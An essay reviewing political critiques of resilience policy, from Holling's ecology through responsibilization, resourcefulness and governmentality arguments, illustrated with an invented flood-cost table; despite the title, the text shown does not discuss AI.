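# Political critiques of resilience, from disaster policy to AI

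## What the critics of resilience claim, and how the claims can be tested

Resilience is the capacity of a person, community or system to absorb a shock, recover from it or adapt to it. Governments, aid agencies and central banks adopted it as a policy aim, most visibly after 2001, and it now appears in plans for floods, terrorism, poverty, climate change and, more recently, advanced AI. From about 2010, geographers and political theorists began to object. They argued, roughly, that resilience policy leaves people to cope with dangers that someone else could have removed. This objection combines at least four claims, and one can be true of a given policy even if the others are not.

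### From ecology to policy

The modern use of "resilience" goes back to *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), a paper about insects, fish and forests by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. The paper distinguishes two properties that his colleagues tended to treat as one. Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the quicker the return and the smaller the swings, the more stable the system. He defined resilience as its ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among its parts.

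The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada, showed Holling that a system can be very unstable and still resilient. The budworm is very rare in most years, but by the time he wrote, its numbers had exploded six times since the early 1700s, destroying much of the mature balsam fir. These outbreaks keep the fir from crowding out the spruce and birch, and young fir grows up again afterwards, so the forest persists with the budworm in it. The Great Lakes were the opposite case. Conditions there were fairly even and fish populations were steady, but several of those populations crashed under heavy fishing and showed no sign of recovery when the fishing eased.

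Holling used "resilience" as a neutral term. He counted crop pests among the highly resilient populations because they vary and disperse so much that people can hardly get rid of them. He also distinguished resilience from a quick return to normal, which was closer to what he called stability. *Resilience for Whom?* (Cretney 2014), a review of the critical literature in geography, finds that policy has largely lost this distinction. Officials invoke Holling's ecological idea but usually act on the engineering one, an efficient return to a single steady state. A policy of returning to normal raises the question of whether normal was good, and Cretney quotes the resilience scholars Walker and Salt on this point: "Undesirable states of systems can be very resilient".

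The term "resilience" spread by several routes. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, points to *Brittle Power*, a book by Amory and L. Hunter Lovins, who called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling; planners of public health and critical infrastructure now use the term too. Rogers (2020), in *The Evolution of Resilience*, writes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 policy makers readily accepted the need to "become more resilient" as a public good, and drew on security, disaster planning and crisis management together. Hurricane Katrina, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 Japanese tsunami gave them further reason to do so. By the time of Cretney's review, the British government had made resilience a high priority, and the World Bank, the World Food Programme and the United Nations office for disaster risk all ran resilience programmes.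 Walker and Cooper (2018), in *Resilience*, add finance and central banking to the list.

The earliest critics argued on scholarly grounds that models built for ecosystems left out power, inequality and people's ability to foresee trouble. The objections turned political as governments adopted the language of resilience. *Genealogies of resilience* (Walker and Cooper, 2011), one of the first political critiques, traced the term from ecology into security and finance and linked it to the economics of Friedrich Hayek. Other critics objected to Britain's Big Society programme, with which the government hoped to make communities more self-reliant, open more services to the market and reduce the role of the state. They called this neoliberalism, which in this literature means extending market competition and self-reliance while withdrawing collective provision. The spread of resilience thinking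 did overlap with that withdrawal, which helps explain why the critics appeared when they did. But the overlap alone cannot show that resilience thinking caused the withdrawal, or even made it easier.

### Where "responsibilization" comes from

The critics' favourite term comes from the study of crime and predates the debate over resilience. Its background is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, the practice of ruling people by shaping how they govern themselves. Rose and Miller (1992) argued that liberal governments depend on "governing at a distance", which means trying to create people and organisations that will run their own affairs within limits. O'Malley (1992), in *Risk, power and crime prevention*, examined situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder to commit by changing the setting. He argued that such methods of managing risk spread or decline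 largely because of the political programmes they are aligned with, not because they work better than the alternatives.

The criminologist Garland (1996), in *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, described a "responsibilization strategy" in British crime policy. He starts with a 1964 government paper, *The War Against Crime*, which expressed no doubt that the state could turn back the rise in offending. From the mid-1980s, official documents commonly conceded that government agencies could not control crime alone. Ministers and officials therefore tried to get others to act. Home Office researchers had set out the procedure in 1980: find the people or organisations able to reduce opportunities for crime, decide whether they have a responsibility to do so, and ask whether anyone can enforce it. The government used leaflets and advertising, supported Neighbourhood Watch groups, and pressed car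 manufacturers to build in better security.

Garland insisted that the state was not simply shedding its functions. Its criminal justice agencies had grown over the same period, and where responsibilization worked, it extended central government's reach while weakening the idea that the state was the public's main protector. Steady budgets therefore don't refute the charge of responsibilization, and a critic of resilience who looks only for budget cuts could miss it.

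The idea spread from crime to welfare. Rose's *Government and Control* (2000) described a state that no longer aspires to guarantee security and acts as a partner and facilitator, while each person must be prudent and provide for their own future. *Responsibilisation in Govermentality Literature* (Juhila, Raitakari and Hansen Löfstrand, 2017) reviews the work that followed. It starts from O'Malley's 2009 dictionary definition, under which individuals become responsible for a task that was previously someone else's duty, usually a state agency's, or that nobody had regarded as a duty. In one study it discusses, Australian policy aimed to make disabled people ready for work and obliged to seek it, but not to increase the number of jobs. Juhila and colleagues prefer the term "advanced liberalism" to "neoliberalism" because parties of both left and right have governed this way. If they are right,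 showing that responsibility has moved to citizens is not enough to show that a policy is neoliberal.

### The four claims

**Responsibilization** means making individuals or communities answerable for handling a risk they did not create, often without the means to do so. This is narrower than Garland's usage. His targets included carmakers whose cars were easy to steal, and he mentions a proposal to make shops bear the cost of prosecuting shoplifters. A critic of resilience would probably welcome a policy that made those firms pay, because they partly contributed to the risk, so the definition needs the words "did not create" to capture the complaint. The part about means comes from the geographers Peck and Tickell. Critics apply their phrase "responsibility without power" to programmes like the Big Society, meaning that the state hands over the task but keeps most of the authority and resources.

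**Normalization of harm** means treating an avoidable harm as a fact of life to be coped with. Garland saw this in crime too. High crime had become a background risk like road traffic, and officials had shifted their attention from its causes to its effects, such as costs and public fear. Cretney finds several critics who say resilience policy also normalizes harm, by creating an atmosphere of constant vigilance in which crisis seems inevitable. The criticism applies only if the harm could have been avoided. An official who tells people on a fault line to expect earthquakes is stating a fact, but if she tells them to expect their flats to collapse, she may be excusing poor construction.

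**Status-quo preservation** means restoring or protecting the arrangements that produced the harm or its unequal distribution. Transformation, by contrast, means changing a system's basic structure. Some scholars reviewed by Cretney think that a focus on adaptive capacity encourages small steps along a path already chosen. But resilience theory has always allowed for transformation, and activists have used resilience to pursue it. Members of the Transition Towns movement, which began in Britain in 2005, want a different economy. Resilience is one of the movement's core principles, and they pursue it through local currencies, community gardens and alternative energy projects. The claim that resilience preserves the status quo therefore cannot be true of every use of the word, and a critic has to say which uses it covers.

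**Crowding out** means that one response reduces the support, money or attention given to another. Critics claim that adaptation, the changes exposed people make so that a harm does less damage, crowds out prevention, which is action that stops a harm from arising or makes it less likely, usually at its source. This claim is the hardest of the four to prove because critics have to show that there would have been more prevention if there had been less adaptation, a situation nobody can observe.

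A policy can shift responsibility to citizens or replace prevention with adaptation, and either can happen without the other. People who treat these claims as one tend to assume that any burden on citizens is a burden of adapting, but members of Neighbourhood Watch take on responsibility for preventing burglaries. If a city pays for a sea wall out of general taxation and then puts less effort into cutting emissions, adaptation has displaced prevention without requiring households to do anything.

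### A flood example

Invented figures help to separate a measure's efficiency from the question of who pays for it. A thousand homes stand downhill from a new estate, and flooding is expected to cost each of them £2,000 a year, or £2m in total. The estate's developer could pay £1m a year for upstream drainage, which would prevent the whole loss. Or each household could pay £500 a year for flood barriers, which would halve its loss.

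| Per year | No action | Upstream drainage | Household barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure | £0 | £1m | £0.5m |
| Flood loss that remains | £2m | £0 | £1m |
| Total cost to everyone | £2m | £1m | £1.5m |
| Borne by the developer | £0 | £1m | £0 |
| Borne by the households | £2m | £0 | £1.5m |
| Loss avoided per £1 spent | n/a | £2 | £2 |

An official who ranks projects by the return on each pound would rank the two options equally, but the households would not, because they would bear no costs under one and £1.5m a year under the other. Even if the council bought the barriers for them, they would still bear £1m a year, because the barriers stop only half the damage.

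A resilience measure can be efficient on any reasonable test and still shift the burden onto households. Drainage has the lower total cost here, but if it cost £1.6m a year, barriers would be the better choice for society as a whole, at £1.5m, and the households' bill would be the same. A better way of ranking projects would therefore not always prevent the shift.

Whether it has shifted the burden depends on what one compares it with. A defender of resilience will naturally compare barriers with no action, and on that comparison they leave each household £500 a year better off. A critic compares them with drainage, and on that comparison they leave each household £1,500 worse off. Which comparison is right depends on whether drainage was a realistic option and whether the developer ought to pay for it. If the estate's roofs and roads send the water downhill, the critic has a good case. If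 the water comes off open moorland, there is no developer to charge, and barriers may be the best option available.

The same figures show one way crowding out could happen without anybody changing their mind about floods. Suppose the households have already bought their barriers and cannot get the money back. Drainage would now prevent only the remaining £1m of damage, for the same £1m a year, so each £1 spent on it would save £1 instead of £2. A council that compares projects by their returns would give it lower priority. If the households could stop paying for barriers once the drains were in, the saving would be £1.5m, which is less than at the start but still more than the drains would cost.

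Normalization depends on whether the council starts to describe flooding as part of life in the valley, and status-quo preservation on whether the developer keeps building as before, so this arithmetic doesn't measure either of them.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Conceptual argument can show what an idea implies without empirical evidence. If resilience means a return to the previous state, then a policy of resilience restores whatever was unjust in that state. But Holling did not use the word this way, and neither do the Transition Towns activists. Cretney suggests that the values of the people who use the term may shape outcomes more than the term does. Rogers goes further and argues that critics decide in advance what resilience is, when they should examine how people put it into practice in each setting. He seems right about claims that concern actual policies, though he also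 accepts that resilience policy affects citizens unevenly and may deepen inequality.

Policy documents show what a government asks and of whom, so they are the natural evidence for responsibilization. They are also evidence, to some extent, for normalization, because a reader can check whether a flood plan mentions the developer. They cannot show whether anyone complied or whether complying helped. Garland, who relied heavily on such documents, said that most of the programmes he described were still at an early stage and that politicians' commitment to Neighbourhood Watch far exceeded its success in preventing crime.

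Field studies are needed to find out what happened in a place. A researcher who spends a year in the valley can learn that tenants are not allowed to alter their landlords' doors, or that residents who met to discuss barriers went on to campaign against the developer. Either finding would matter to the claims about means and about the status quo, and neither would appear in the council's plan. However, findings from one valley may not apply to another.

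Statistics can show who gained and who lost across many places, including differences that an average conceals. If 400 of the thousand households cannot afford barriers, they go on losing £2,000 a year while their neighbours bear £1,500, so the people least able to pay bear the most. But statisticians can compare only places and policies that exist, and where nobody built the drains, they have no record of what the drains would have saved.

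The crowding-out claim is the best suited to experiments, because an experiment can isolate the effect of a framing. A researcher could tell a random half of a sample about household flood barriers, then ask everyone whether the developer should pay for drainage. A difference between the two groups, in either direction, would be good evidence that talk of adaptation changes support for prevention, but much weaker evidence about how a council spends its budget over ten years.

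## Arguments from geography that resilience favours existing arrangements

Geographers were arguing about adaptation to disasters long before governments adopted resilience as an aim. In *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters* (1976), Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner attributed the increase in disasters to people's growing vulnerability, and questioned the common assumption that more extreme natural events were the cause. Vulnerability here means how badly a hazard is likely to hurt people given their position in society, which can affect, for example, whether they have to live on a flood plain.

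Some geographers have argued that the word "adaptation" can be misleading. *Interpretations of Calamity* (1983), which challenged the "dominant view" of hazards research, includes a chapter by the geographer Michael Watts on drought among peasants in northern Nigeria. Watts criticised cultural ecology, a school of anthropology that studied how human groups shape their environment and are shaped by it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Political ecology*, cultural ecologists tried to understand how bounded groups adapt toward functional stability. Watts objected to treating a village as a self-regulating system. Nigerian villages were sharply unequal, and their poorest farmers were largely powerless to make the changes that might have protected them from drought. It is accurate to say that a household adapts when it eats less in a dry year, but this doesn't explain why the household next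 door has grain to sell.

Watts later made a similar complaint about resilience. *From vulnerability to resilience* (Watts 2016) argues that resilience thinking took the idea of vulnerability from political ecologists, who study how power and property shape people's relations with nature, and removed its critical edge. The older argument shows that anyone who studies adaptation without considering property and power will tend to mistake a constraint for a choice. It does not imply that people should not adapt, since poor farmers who could not change the price of grain still had to get through the drought.

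### From resilience to resourcefulness

*From Resilience to Resourcefulness* (MacKinnon and Derickson, 2012) turns such suspicions into a direct argument that places should not aim for resilience. The argument relies on three premises.

MacKinnon and Derickson begin by claiming that an ecological concept becomes conservative when people apply it to social relations. An ecologist asks how a forest keeps functioning when something disturbs it from outside. If a planner asks the same question about a city, the city's present social order becomes the thing to keep functioning. DeVerteuil and Golubchikov (2016), in *Can resilience be redeemed?*, quote the central passage, in which MacKinnon and Derickson complain that neither the nature of "the system" nor its desirability receives critical scrutiny. Social divisions therefore tend to be overlooked. Unlike an ecologist studying a forest, a planner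 has to ask who profits from the system's present state.

They add that state agencies and experts from outside a community decide what makes it resilient, and residents have to measure up. Their last premise is that focusing on the resilience of places is focusing on the wrong scale, because the processes that shape it operate mainly across capitalist social relations as a whole. If a company closes a town's only factory because it can produce more cheaply abroad, the town can retrain the workers, but the council can do very little about the wage gap that drew the company away.

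Each of these premises could be true without the others. The premise about ecology concerns what resilience means, the one about outsiders concerns who has been using the concept, and the one about scale concerns what causes hardship in a place. Only the first, as a claim about meaning, could show that resilience policy *must* favour existing arrangements. The other two can show at most that it usually favours them or can do little to change them.

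MacKinnon and Derickson want community groups to foster resourcefulness instead of resilience. Resourcefulness has four components. A community needs resources, including spare time and the ability to organise as well as money. It needs technical knowledge and skills, so that residents can follow a budget or challenge a planning decision. It needs its own local or indigenous knowledge, so that people can explain their situation in their own terms rather than officials'. And it needs recognition, meaning that its members see themselves, and are seen by others, as entitled to make claims. A Loughborough University project, A Critical Engagement with Communication for Social Changemaking, has taken up the idea. Its entry *Resourcefulness* describes it as identifying the tools available for social change while recognising how unequally society distributes them.

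In the earlier example of the flooded valley, an official who wanted resilience might count the homes with flood barriers. One who wanted resourcefulness would help residents get a hydrologist's report, a lawyer and a hearing at the planning committee, which might let them make the developer pay for drainage.

DeVerteuil and Golubchikov object that governments can co-opt resourcefulness as easily as resilience. A council could close a youth club and praise the neighbourhood's resourcefulness in running its own. MacKinnon and Derickson's definition excludes this use, since a community given a task but no resources is not resourceful in their sense. But Holling's definition of resilience also excluded a simple return to normal, and officials mostly ignored that, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to respect a newer definition more.

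### Whether the concept itself is conservative

Resilience theorists can answer the charge of conservatism by pointing out that their theory includes transformation. A 2004 paper by Brian Walker, Holling and two colleagues discussed resilience together with adaptability and "transformability". As Cretney reports, Carl Folke thought that transformation occurs when the present system becomes untenable or undesirable, and Walker and Salt wrote that it requires people to be prepared to change, to have options for changing and to have the capacity to carry out the change. Walker and Salt also advised against delay, because the longer an undesirable system operates, the more resources become embedded in it and the more painful it is to leave.

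However, the 2004 paper defined resilience as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while retaining "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks". If tenant farmers take over the land after a drought and run it as a cooperative, the system of tenancy has transformed, so by this definition it was not resilient. MacKinnon and Derickson are therefore right that the definition favours persistence. Their criticism of the theory is weaker, because these theorists did not say that every system deserves to persist.

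Other scholars define resilience to include change. White and O'Hare, whom DeVerteuil and Golubchikov cite, distinguish an "equilibrium resilience" that accepts the status quo from an "evolutionary resilience" open to a new normality. This avoids the charge of conservatism, but it lets the word cover opposite outcomes. In *Resilience: A Right-Wingers' Ploy?*, the geographer Mykhnenko (2016) collects thirty definitions from different disciplines. In one of them, by the economic geographers Martin and Sunley, a regional economy is resilient if it maintains its previous path of development, returns to it, or moves to a new and sustainable one. A region that rebuilds its coal industry and a region that replaces it could both qualify. Mykhnenko calls resilience a "fuzzy" concept, and its defenders make it fuzzier by broadening it in this way. It seems better to keep the narrow definition and accept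 that resilience is sometimes bad.

This leaves open who decides when a system is bad. Whether it is "untenable" can be observed, but whether it is "undesirable" is a judgement, and people in different positions will judge differently. Muriel Cote and Andrea Nightingale raised this in 2012 by asking "resilience of what, and for whom?" According to Cretney, they argued that scholars had neglected this question because resilience theory's ties with ecology led them to assume that natural and social systems work on similar principles. Olsson and colleagues, whose review Mykhnenko calls the most devastating critique of resilience theory, add that the boundaries of a system can be hard to draw and that people interpret social "feedback" according to their power. Algae in a lake respond to fertiliser whatever anybody thinks of it, but a landlord may see social feedback such as a rent strike as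 a disturbance to the system, while a tenant may see it as evidence that the system is failing.

A single recovery can count as both a success and a failure, depending on what is treated as the system. After a storm, landlords in a district of rented homes might repair their buildings within a year, raise the rents to recover the cost and find new tenants, while half of the old tenants move away. The housing market has then been very resilient, but the community that lived there has not. Resilience theory offers no way of choosing between these descriptions, and whoever writes the recovery plan will choose one, perhaps without noticing.

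Once somebody has chosen a system, a policy that aims only at its resilience will necessarily favour keeping that system over replacing it, but the policy need not favour the rich or the market. DeVerteuil and Golubchikov give the example of what they call residuals of a more equitable order, such as social housing and voluntary services that operate outside the market, which are also existing arrangements. When a government tries to sell off social housing, tenants who keep it going are preserving the status quo, and most critics of resilience would support them. The critics' charge that resilience preserves the status quo also depends on what caused the harm, which no definition of resilience can settle.

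Cretney suggests that a theorist could use resilience to argue against a policy of endless recovery. She argues that if people want to be resilient to climate change, it makes little adaptive sense to keep preparing for disasters without tackling their causes. She also thinks that growing inequality may erode resilience in the technical sense, because societies often reorganise after periods of high inequality. But she calls relying on such a change "a huge gamble" with the welfare of future generations, since it might take a long time to come.

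### Who gets to define resilience

MacKinnon and Derickson claim that outsiders define resilience, but in practice this varies. The Transition Towns movement wrote its own definition. Its handbook, quoted by Mykhnenko, calls a settlement resilient if it does not collapse "at first sight of oil or food shortages" and can adapt to disturbance. According to two researchers cited by Cretney, the movement treats resilience as more or less the same as localisation, an idea with no firm basis in the academic theory. The researchers consider this a problem, but it is also fairly good evidence that activists can define resilience without relying on experts.

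States have not always had a definition of resilience ready to impose, either. Mykhnenko found no mention of resilience in the national security strategies that President Bush signed in 2002 and 2006. President Obama endorsed it in his 2010 strategy, and by its own account the Department of Homeland Security then spent the year discussing what it meant. *Resilience as the policing of critique* (2022), an article in international relations, goes further and argues that resilience thinking rose to power and came to look like common sense without being anyone's political project. If so, critics who try to expose the powerful people behind it will have little success.

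This is a fair objection to the claim that governments invented resilience to serve their own ends, but MacKinnon and Derickson's argument does not depend on that claim. An agency that took its definition from a confused internal discussion can still make it a condition of a grant, and a community group that wants the grant will have to satisfy it. MacKinnon and Derickson's premise concerns who can enforce a definition, which a transition group cannot do by publishing a handbook.

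It is also unclear how much would improve if communities defined resilience themselves. Many studies of community resilience measure social capital, roughly the trust and connections among residents. Cretney notes that geographers have criticised this work for romanticising communities, since closely knit groups can exclude people and be hostile to outsiders. Local definitions can serve the people who control local decisions, just as outside definitions can serve the state. A homeowners' association, for example, might define resilience as maintaining property prices and keeping out new tenants.

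### Places and the forces that shape them

In principle, resilience theory can account for systems at different scales. Gunderson and Holling's panarchy model connects systems of every size, "from a drop of water to the biosphere" in the publisher's description quoted by Mykhnenko. Each system passes through a cycle of rapid growth, conservation, collapse and reorganisation, and events at one level affect the others. A theorist could therefore model both a town and the world markets on which its fortunes depend.

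The model leaves out responsibility. Describing a factory closure as the collapse phase of a regional cycle makes it look like a natural event, such as the death of an old tree, even though a board of directors voted for it. If the closure was avoidable, this is a case of normalization. Critics also question whether the cycle is an accurate description. Alf Hornborg, one of the critics whom Cretney reviews, argues that it depends on an idea of societal collapse that many social scientists reject as poor history, and Mykhnenko cites ecologists who regarded the cycle as a useful metaphor rather than a testable hypothesis.

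New York is a better test of MacKinnon and Derickson's premise about scale than any model. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, commissions for the state and the city recommended stronger coastal defences and improvements to the sewers, power supply and transport. Mykhnenko, who generally defends resilience, accepts that the city has to prepare in this way, but says that the environmental problem extends far beyond the state's boundary and that its solution is political. New York can build a flood wall, but it can do little by itself about sea level. The premise is convincing as a claim about prevention, because a place usually cannot remove the cause of what threatens it. It is much less convincing as a claim about adaptation, because the city is a sensible place to decide where a flood wall goes.

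DeVerteuil and Golubchikov reply that not everything in a place is a product of neoliberalism or a response to it. Their examples include religious charities that refuse state funding to stay independent, and local welfare in California, which the law mandates and which they describe as virtually "austerity-proof". The Californian example is awkward for them because, if the law protects local welfare, it survived through a decision made at a larger scale than the neighbourhoods that depend on it, which is close to MacKinnon and Derickson's argument.

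The premise is also a problem for the case for resourcefulness. Community groups are supposed to foster resourcefulness, but a group with a lawyer and a hydrologist still has no control over world markets. Proponents would presumably answer that a resourceful community can take part in politics beyond its own borders and join with others who want the same change. That seems reasonable, but a defender of resilience can say the same about a community that has survived.

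### Whether coping leads to change or delays it

DeVerteuil and Golubchikov's defence centres on this last possibility. They draw on the geographer Cindi Katz, who distinguished three kinds of response to hardship. *Resilience* is getting by, through care and mutual help, in circumstances people cannot alter. *Reworking* is changing those circumstances enough to make life more workable. *Resistance* is confronting the oppression behind them. DeVerteuil and Golubchikov argue that resilience often comes before resistance and makes it possible. Their clearest case is gentrification, in which rising rents drive poorer residents out of a district. People who have left cannot organise against their displacement, so staying put is both a political act and a precondition for others.

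Diprose (2014), in *Resilience is futile*, also starts from Katz and accepts that resilience sometimes complements resistance, but fears that it more often replaces it. In her view, resilience encourages people to tolerate insecurity and inequality, to treat a collective struggle as a test of personal character, and to put off radical demands indefinitely while they work on themselves. She understands its appeal, and includes a fuel poverty campaigner friend's reply that people need some way to respond to a society that makes them ill.

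Both sides may be describing something real. People must survive to resist, but many survive and never resist, so the gentrification case does not show that helping people to cope makes change more likely. Nor does Diprose's argument show that coping makes change less likely, because people who put up with an injustice might have done so anyway. To settle this, researchers would have to follow people who received help in coping and similar people who did not, and compare how many in each group went on to make demands.

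DeVerteuil and Golubchikov concede that resilience works slowly and on a small scale, that it is not very effective at producing new large-scale systems, and that governments can use it to hide the fact that they have abandoned people. They then claim that without people plugging the gaps "we really would risk totalitarianism or social collapse". They offer no evidence for anything so drastic, but their case doesn't need it, because families who lose a service this winter cannot wait for a different economic system.

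### Whether resilience belongs to the right

Mykhnenko asks whether resilience is a right-wing idea and concludes that critics have "highly exaggerated" the danger of conservatives and neoliberals exploiting it. Some of his evidence is weak. He counted 24,146 academic papers on resilience up to June 2015 and found that only about a tenth of the research came from the social sciences. This shows that most researchers who use the word study things like lakes, children or materials, which no critic would dispute. He also made a word cloud from the titles of 331 publications in law, planning, political science and related fields, and found that "public sector" and "reform" were missing. But academics wrote those titles, and some were probably critics of resilience, so the missing words are little evidence of what governments did.

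His account of the Big Society is more informative. David Cameron launched the programme in May 2010, and the Big Society Network, set up to promote it, invited local groups to apply for help with community projects. The network had predicted a million groups but got 64. It collapsed in debt in November 2014, after spending at least £2.5m of public money. Mykhnenko takes this as a sign that self-help gave British conservatives no workable narrative for their spending cuts. He may be right, but the programme's failure does not answer the critics' charge. If a government withdraws a service in the hope that volunteers will replace it, and none appear, the people who relied on the service are worse off than if the plan had worked.

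Mykhnenko's best argument is historical. Free-market politicians were praising self-reliance about two centuries before anyone wrote about resilience in society, and they could go on doing so if the word disappeared. Greens and anti-capitalists have also adopted resilience as an argument against free trade and globalisation. It is therefore hard to argue that resilience belongs to the right, or that the right depends on it. But this history does not refute the charge that resilience preserves the status quo, because any political party can protect an unjust arrangement, and Mykhnenko accepts that governments could use resilience to shift responsibility onto vulnerable communities.

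Some critics no longer claim that resilience has a single political meaning. Joseph was among those who linked it to neoliberalism and governmentality, but Humbert and Joseph later wrote in *The Politics of Resilience* that no "one" logic of resilience informs every use of the word. The remaining claim is that governments mostly use resilience to keep things as they are. DeVerteuil and Golubchikov complain that critical geographers look only for co-opted forms of resilience and so find nothing else. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to DeVerteuil and Golubchikov, who chose the charities and welfare offices they studied because these had survived. Neither they nor MacKinnon and Derickson sampled resilience policies and counted how many protected an arrangement that had caused the harm.

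## Arguments from political theory about the resilient subject

Many political theorists conclude that resilience policy needs a person who expects trouble, copes with it alone and no longer hopes to stop it. They call this person the resilient subject. "Subject" here refers both to how those who govern a person see her and to how she learns to see herself.

### Governing through self-reliance

Most of these theorists start from Foucault's idea of governmentality, a kind of power that relies little on commands. A government worried about floods could order every household to fit a barrier and fine those that refused. Alternatively, it could publish a map of the risky streets, let insurers use it to set prices, and send everybody a checklist. The second policy doesn't force anyone to act, but a family that does nothing begins to look careless, perhaps even to itself. Followers of Foucault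 say that a government using the second policy rules through people's freedom, because it needs them to choose.

Governmentality is a method of governing, and it isn't necessarily bad. Campaigns to make children brush their teeth use much the same method. A critic who shows that resilience policy is a form of governmentality therefore still has to say what is wrong with the policy.

Joseph (2016), in *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, examines foreign aid and intervention using documents from the European Union, the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. In many of them he finds the argument that the world is too complex to predict or control, which a record of failed interventions seems to confirm. According to this argument, outside powers cannot promise protection, so people in poor countries must learn to adapt while donors encourage and monitor them.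 Joseph calls the premises "failure" and the conclusion "denial", because in it the international community denies that it has either the ability or the obligation to do more. This makes people responsible for their own well-being without necessarily giving them control over it.

Joseph accepts that resilience programmes offer people real opportunities to learn and use their initiative. He objects that officials offer these opportunities in everyday life while denying that people can affect anything larger.

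These arguments depend heavily on whether officials believe what they say about complexity. Joseph treats such talk largely as a way of justifying decisions about who should govern what. In *Resilience as the policing of critique*, which reviews the main political readings of resilience, Peter Finkenbusch notices an oddity in the outlook Joseph describes. Officials hold that the world as a whole is unknowable, yet they seem to know quite well how a household ought to behave. This could be sensible, though it looks like an excuse. Nobody can predict which year the rains will fail, but stored grain will help whenever they do. Checking what an agency could have controlled would be more telling. Staff who call a drought unpredictable are probably right, but they are making an excuse if they say the same about a trade rule their own government wrote.

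In an earlier article, Joseph applied the label "neoliberal" mainly to what he calls the "Anglo-Saxon" understanding of resilience, and he later compared several countries. His claim is therefore narrower than some readers assume.

### Holling's forests and Hayek's markets

In their 2011 article, Walker and Cooper compare Holling with Hayek to try to explain why governments found this view of the world so easy to accept.

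Holling argued against "maximum sustained yield", the practice of calculating how much fish or timber people could take from a system every year indefinitely. He warned that holding the yield steady might weaken the system until it could collapse after a chance event that it would once have absorbed. He thought managers should keep their options open and start from "the recognition of our ignorance".

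Hayek argued in 1945 that no economic planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among individuals, but that floating prices bring it together without anyone's direction. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he blamed the crises of the day on governments that thought they could manage an economy, and warned that more intervention could produce more crises. He also attacked *The Limits to Growth*, a report that predicted ecological damage from endless economic growth. He came to describe the market as a spontaneous order, one that nobody designs and that arises as people adjust to each other. In 1978 he wrote that rules of conduct survive by proving useful, as shown by the "resilience and progressive expansion" of the society that follows them.

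Holling and Hayek both distrusted prediction, gave up the idea of a natural equilibrium and thought that central control could cause the breakdowns it was meant to prevent. Late in their careers, both extended their theories to nature and society together. Holling described both ecosystems and organisations as building up "capital", meaning a system's stored potential for change. They had begun with opposite worries, Holling about what industry was doing to forests and fisheries, and Hayek about what the state was doing to markets. Walker and Cooper argue that their positions have since merged in the language of resilience.

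Walker and Cooper admit that Holling never cited Hayek. They claim that Hayek's influence made policy makers receptive to Holling's later ideas, but their evidence is mostly the resemblance between the two men's ideas. One of their own examples counts against them. After the financial crisis, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers with the SARS epidemic, and said that a complex, adaptive network had come under stress in both. Nout Wellink, who chaired the international committee of banking supervisors, wanted new rules that would make complexity "more manageable". Both officials used complexity to argue for reforming regulation, whereas Hayek had used it to argue against regulation. Walker and Cooper call this ironic, but it also damages their argument, because a view about the limits of knowledge has no fixed politics if a libertarian and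 a central banker can draw opposite conclusions from it.

They also argue that resilience is unusually hard to criticise. Complex systems theory began among critics of Cold War planning, many of them environmentalists or on the left, and it treats disruption as part of how a system works. Walker and Cooper cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that a complex social system develops through departures from its normal state, so its opponents help it develop. For example, if a town's flood plan fails and the residents complain, the agency in charge can thank them, call the flood a chance to learn, and write a new resilience plan. If no flood comes, the agency can say that the old plan worked. Walker and Cooper conclude that only "counter-systemic" thinking, which rejects the terms of the theory, can challenge it.

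But an agency that improves its plan because residents complained has done what they wanted. The problem is counting every outcome as a success, and the usual remedy is to ask officials in advance what result would count as a failure. Some criticism is also too specific to absorb. For example, a demand that a developer pay for drainage is met only if the developer pays.

The geographer Kevin Grove, in a 2018 book that Finkenbusch discusses, explains more precisely how officials absorb criticism. He argues that officials who believe all knowledge is partial welcome dissent because they can use it, so critique becomes the "motor" of government. However, they take only the parts they can combine with what they already have. Fishermen can tell an agency which streets the tide reaches first, and its staff will add this to their model. If the fishermen also say that a hotel company took the higher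 ground where they used to live, the staff may have no way to include this in the model. A researcher could look for this filtering by comparing the minutes of a public meeting with the plan that followed.

Walker and Cooper's article also complicates the charge that resilience preserves the status quo, because powerful people can benefit from transformation too. Walker and Cooper report that after Hurricane Katrina, the US Department of Homeland Security presented natural disasters as opportunities for the selective transformation of cities, and that the "regeneration" of New Orleans then excluded poor African Americans.

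### What a genealogy can prove

A genealogy, in Foucault's sense, is a history of how an idea or practice came together, often by accident, from parts with different purposes. Critics who rely on one risk committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, and chemists don't reject it for that reason. If Walker and Cooper argued that resilience policy is bad because it resembles Hayek's philosophy, they would be committing this fallacy and also treating a resemblance as an origin. They come close when they accuse Holling's later theory of "collusion" with a market-based approach to managing nature.

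Their argument can be read differently. Finkenbusch cites the philosopher Colin Koopman, who holds that a genealogy shows which questions need asking, and neither justifies nor discredits a practice. But the history of a belief sometimes removes a reason for holding it. For example, if a minister cites the science of complex systems to claim that floods can't be predicted, a historian can point out that Holling drew his conclusions from insects, fish and forests, so the minister can't use him as an authority on a drain below a housing estate. This would show that somebody has to find out whether anyone could have predicted the flood.

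Philippe Bourbeau, a political scientist, argued in *On Resilience* (2018) that critics tracing the genealogy of resilience had tied it too closely to ecology and neoliberalism and had neglected other sources. In psychology, for example, researchers had long studied why some children do well despite severe hardship. His objection holds up, because the self-help books and army training courses that other critics complain about seem to owe more to those psychologists than to Hayek. But resilience can still be criticized for responsibilization, since psychological advice can also treat a social problem as a personal one.

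### Danger as a permanent condition

Evans and Reid give probably the bleakest account of the resilient subject in *Dangerously exposed*. They claim that policy makers want people to abandon the dream of security and embrace danger. In their account, resilience doctrine holds that danger is permanent and that exposure to it is good for people because they learn and grow from it. Somebody who held both beliefs would keep adjusting herself to the world and stop trying to change it. Reid says in an interview for Truthout, *Julian Reid on the Rise of Resilience*, that this requires people to change how they think about themselves as well as about the world.

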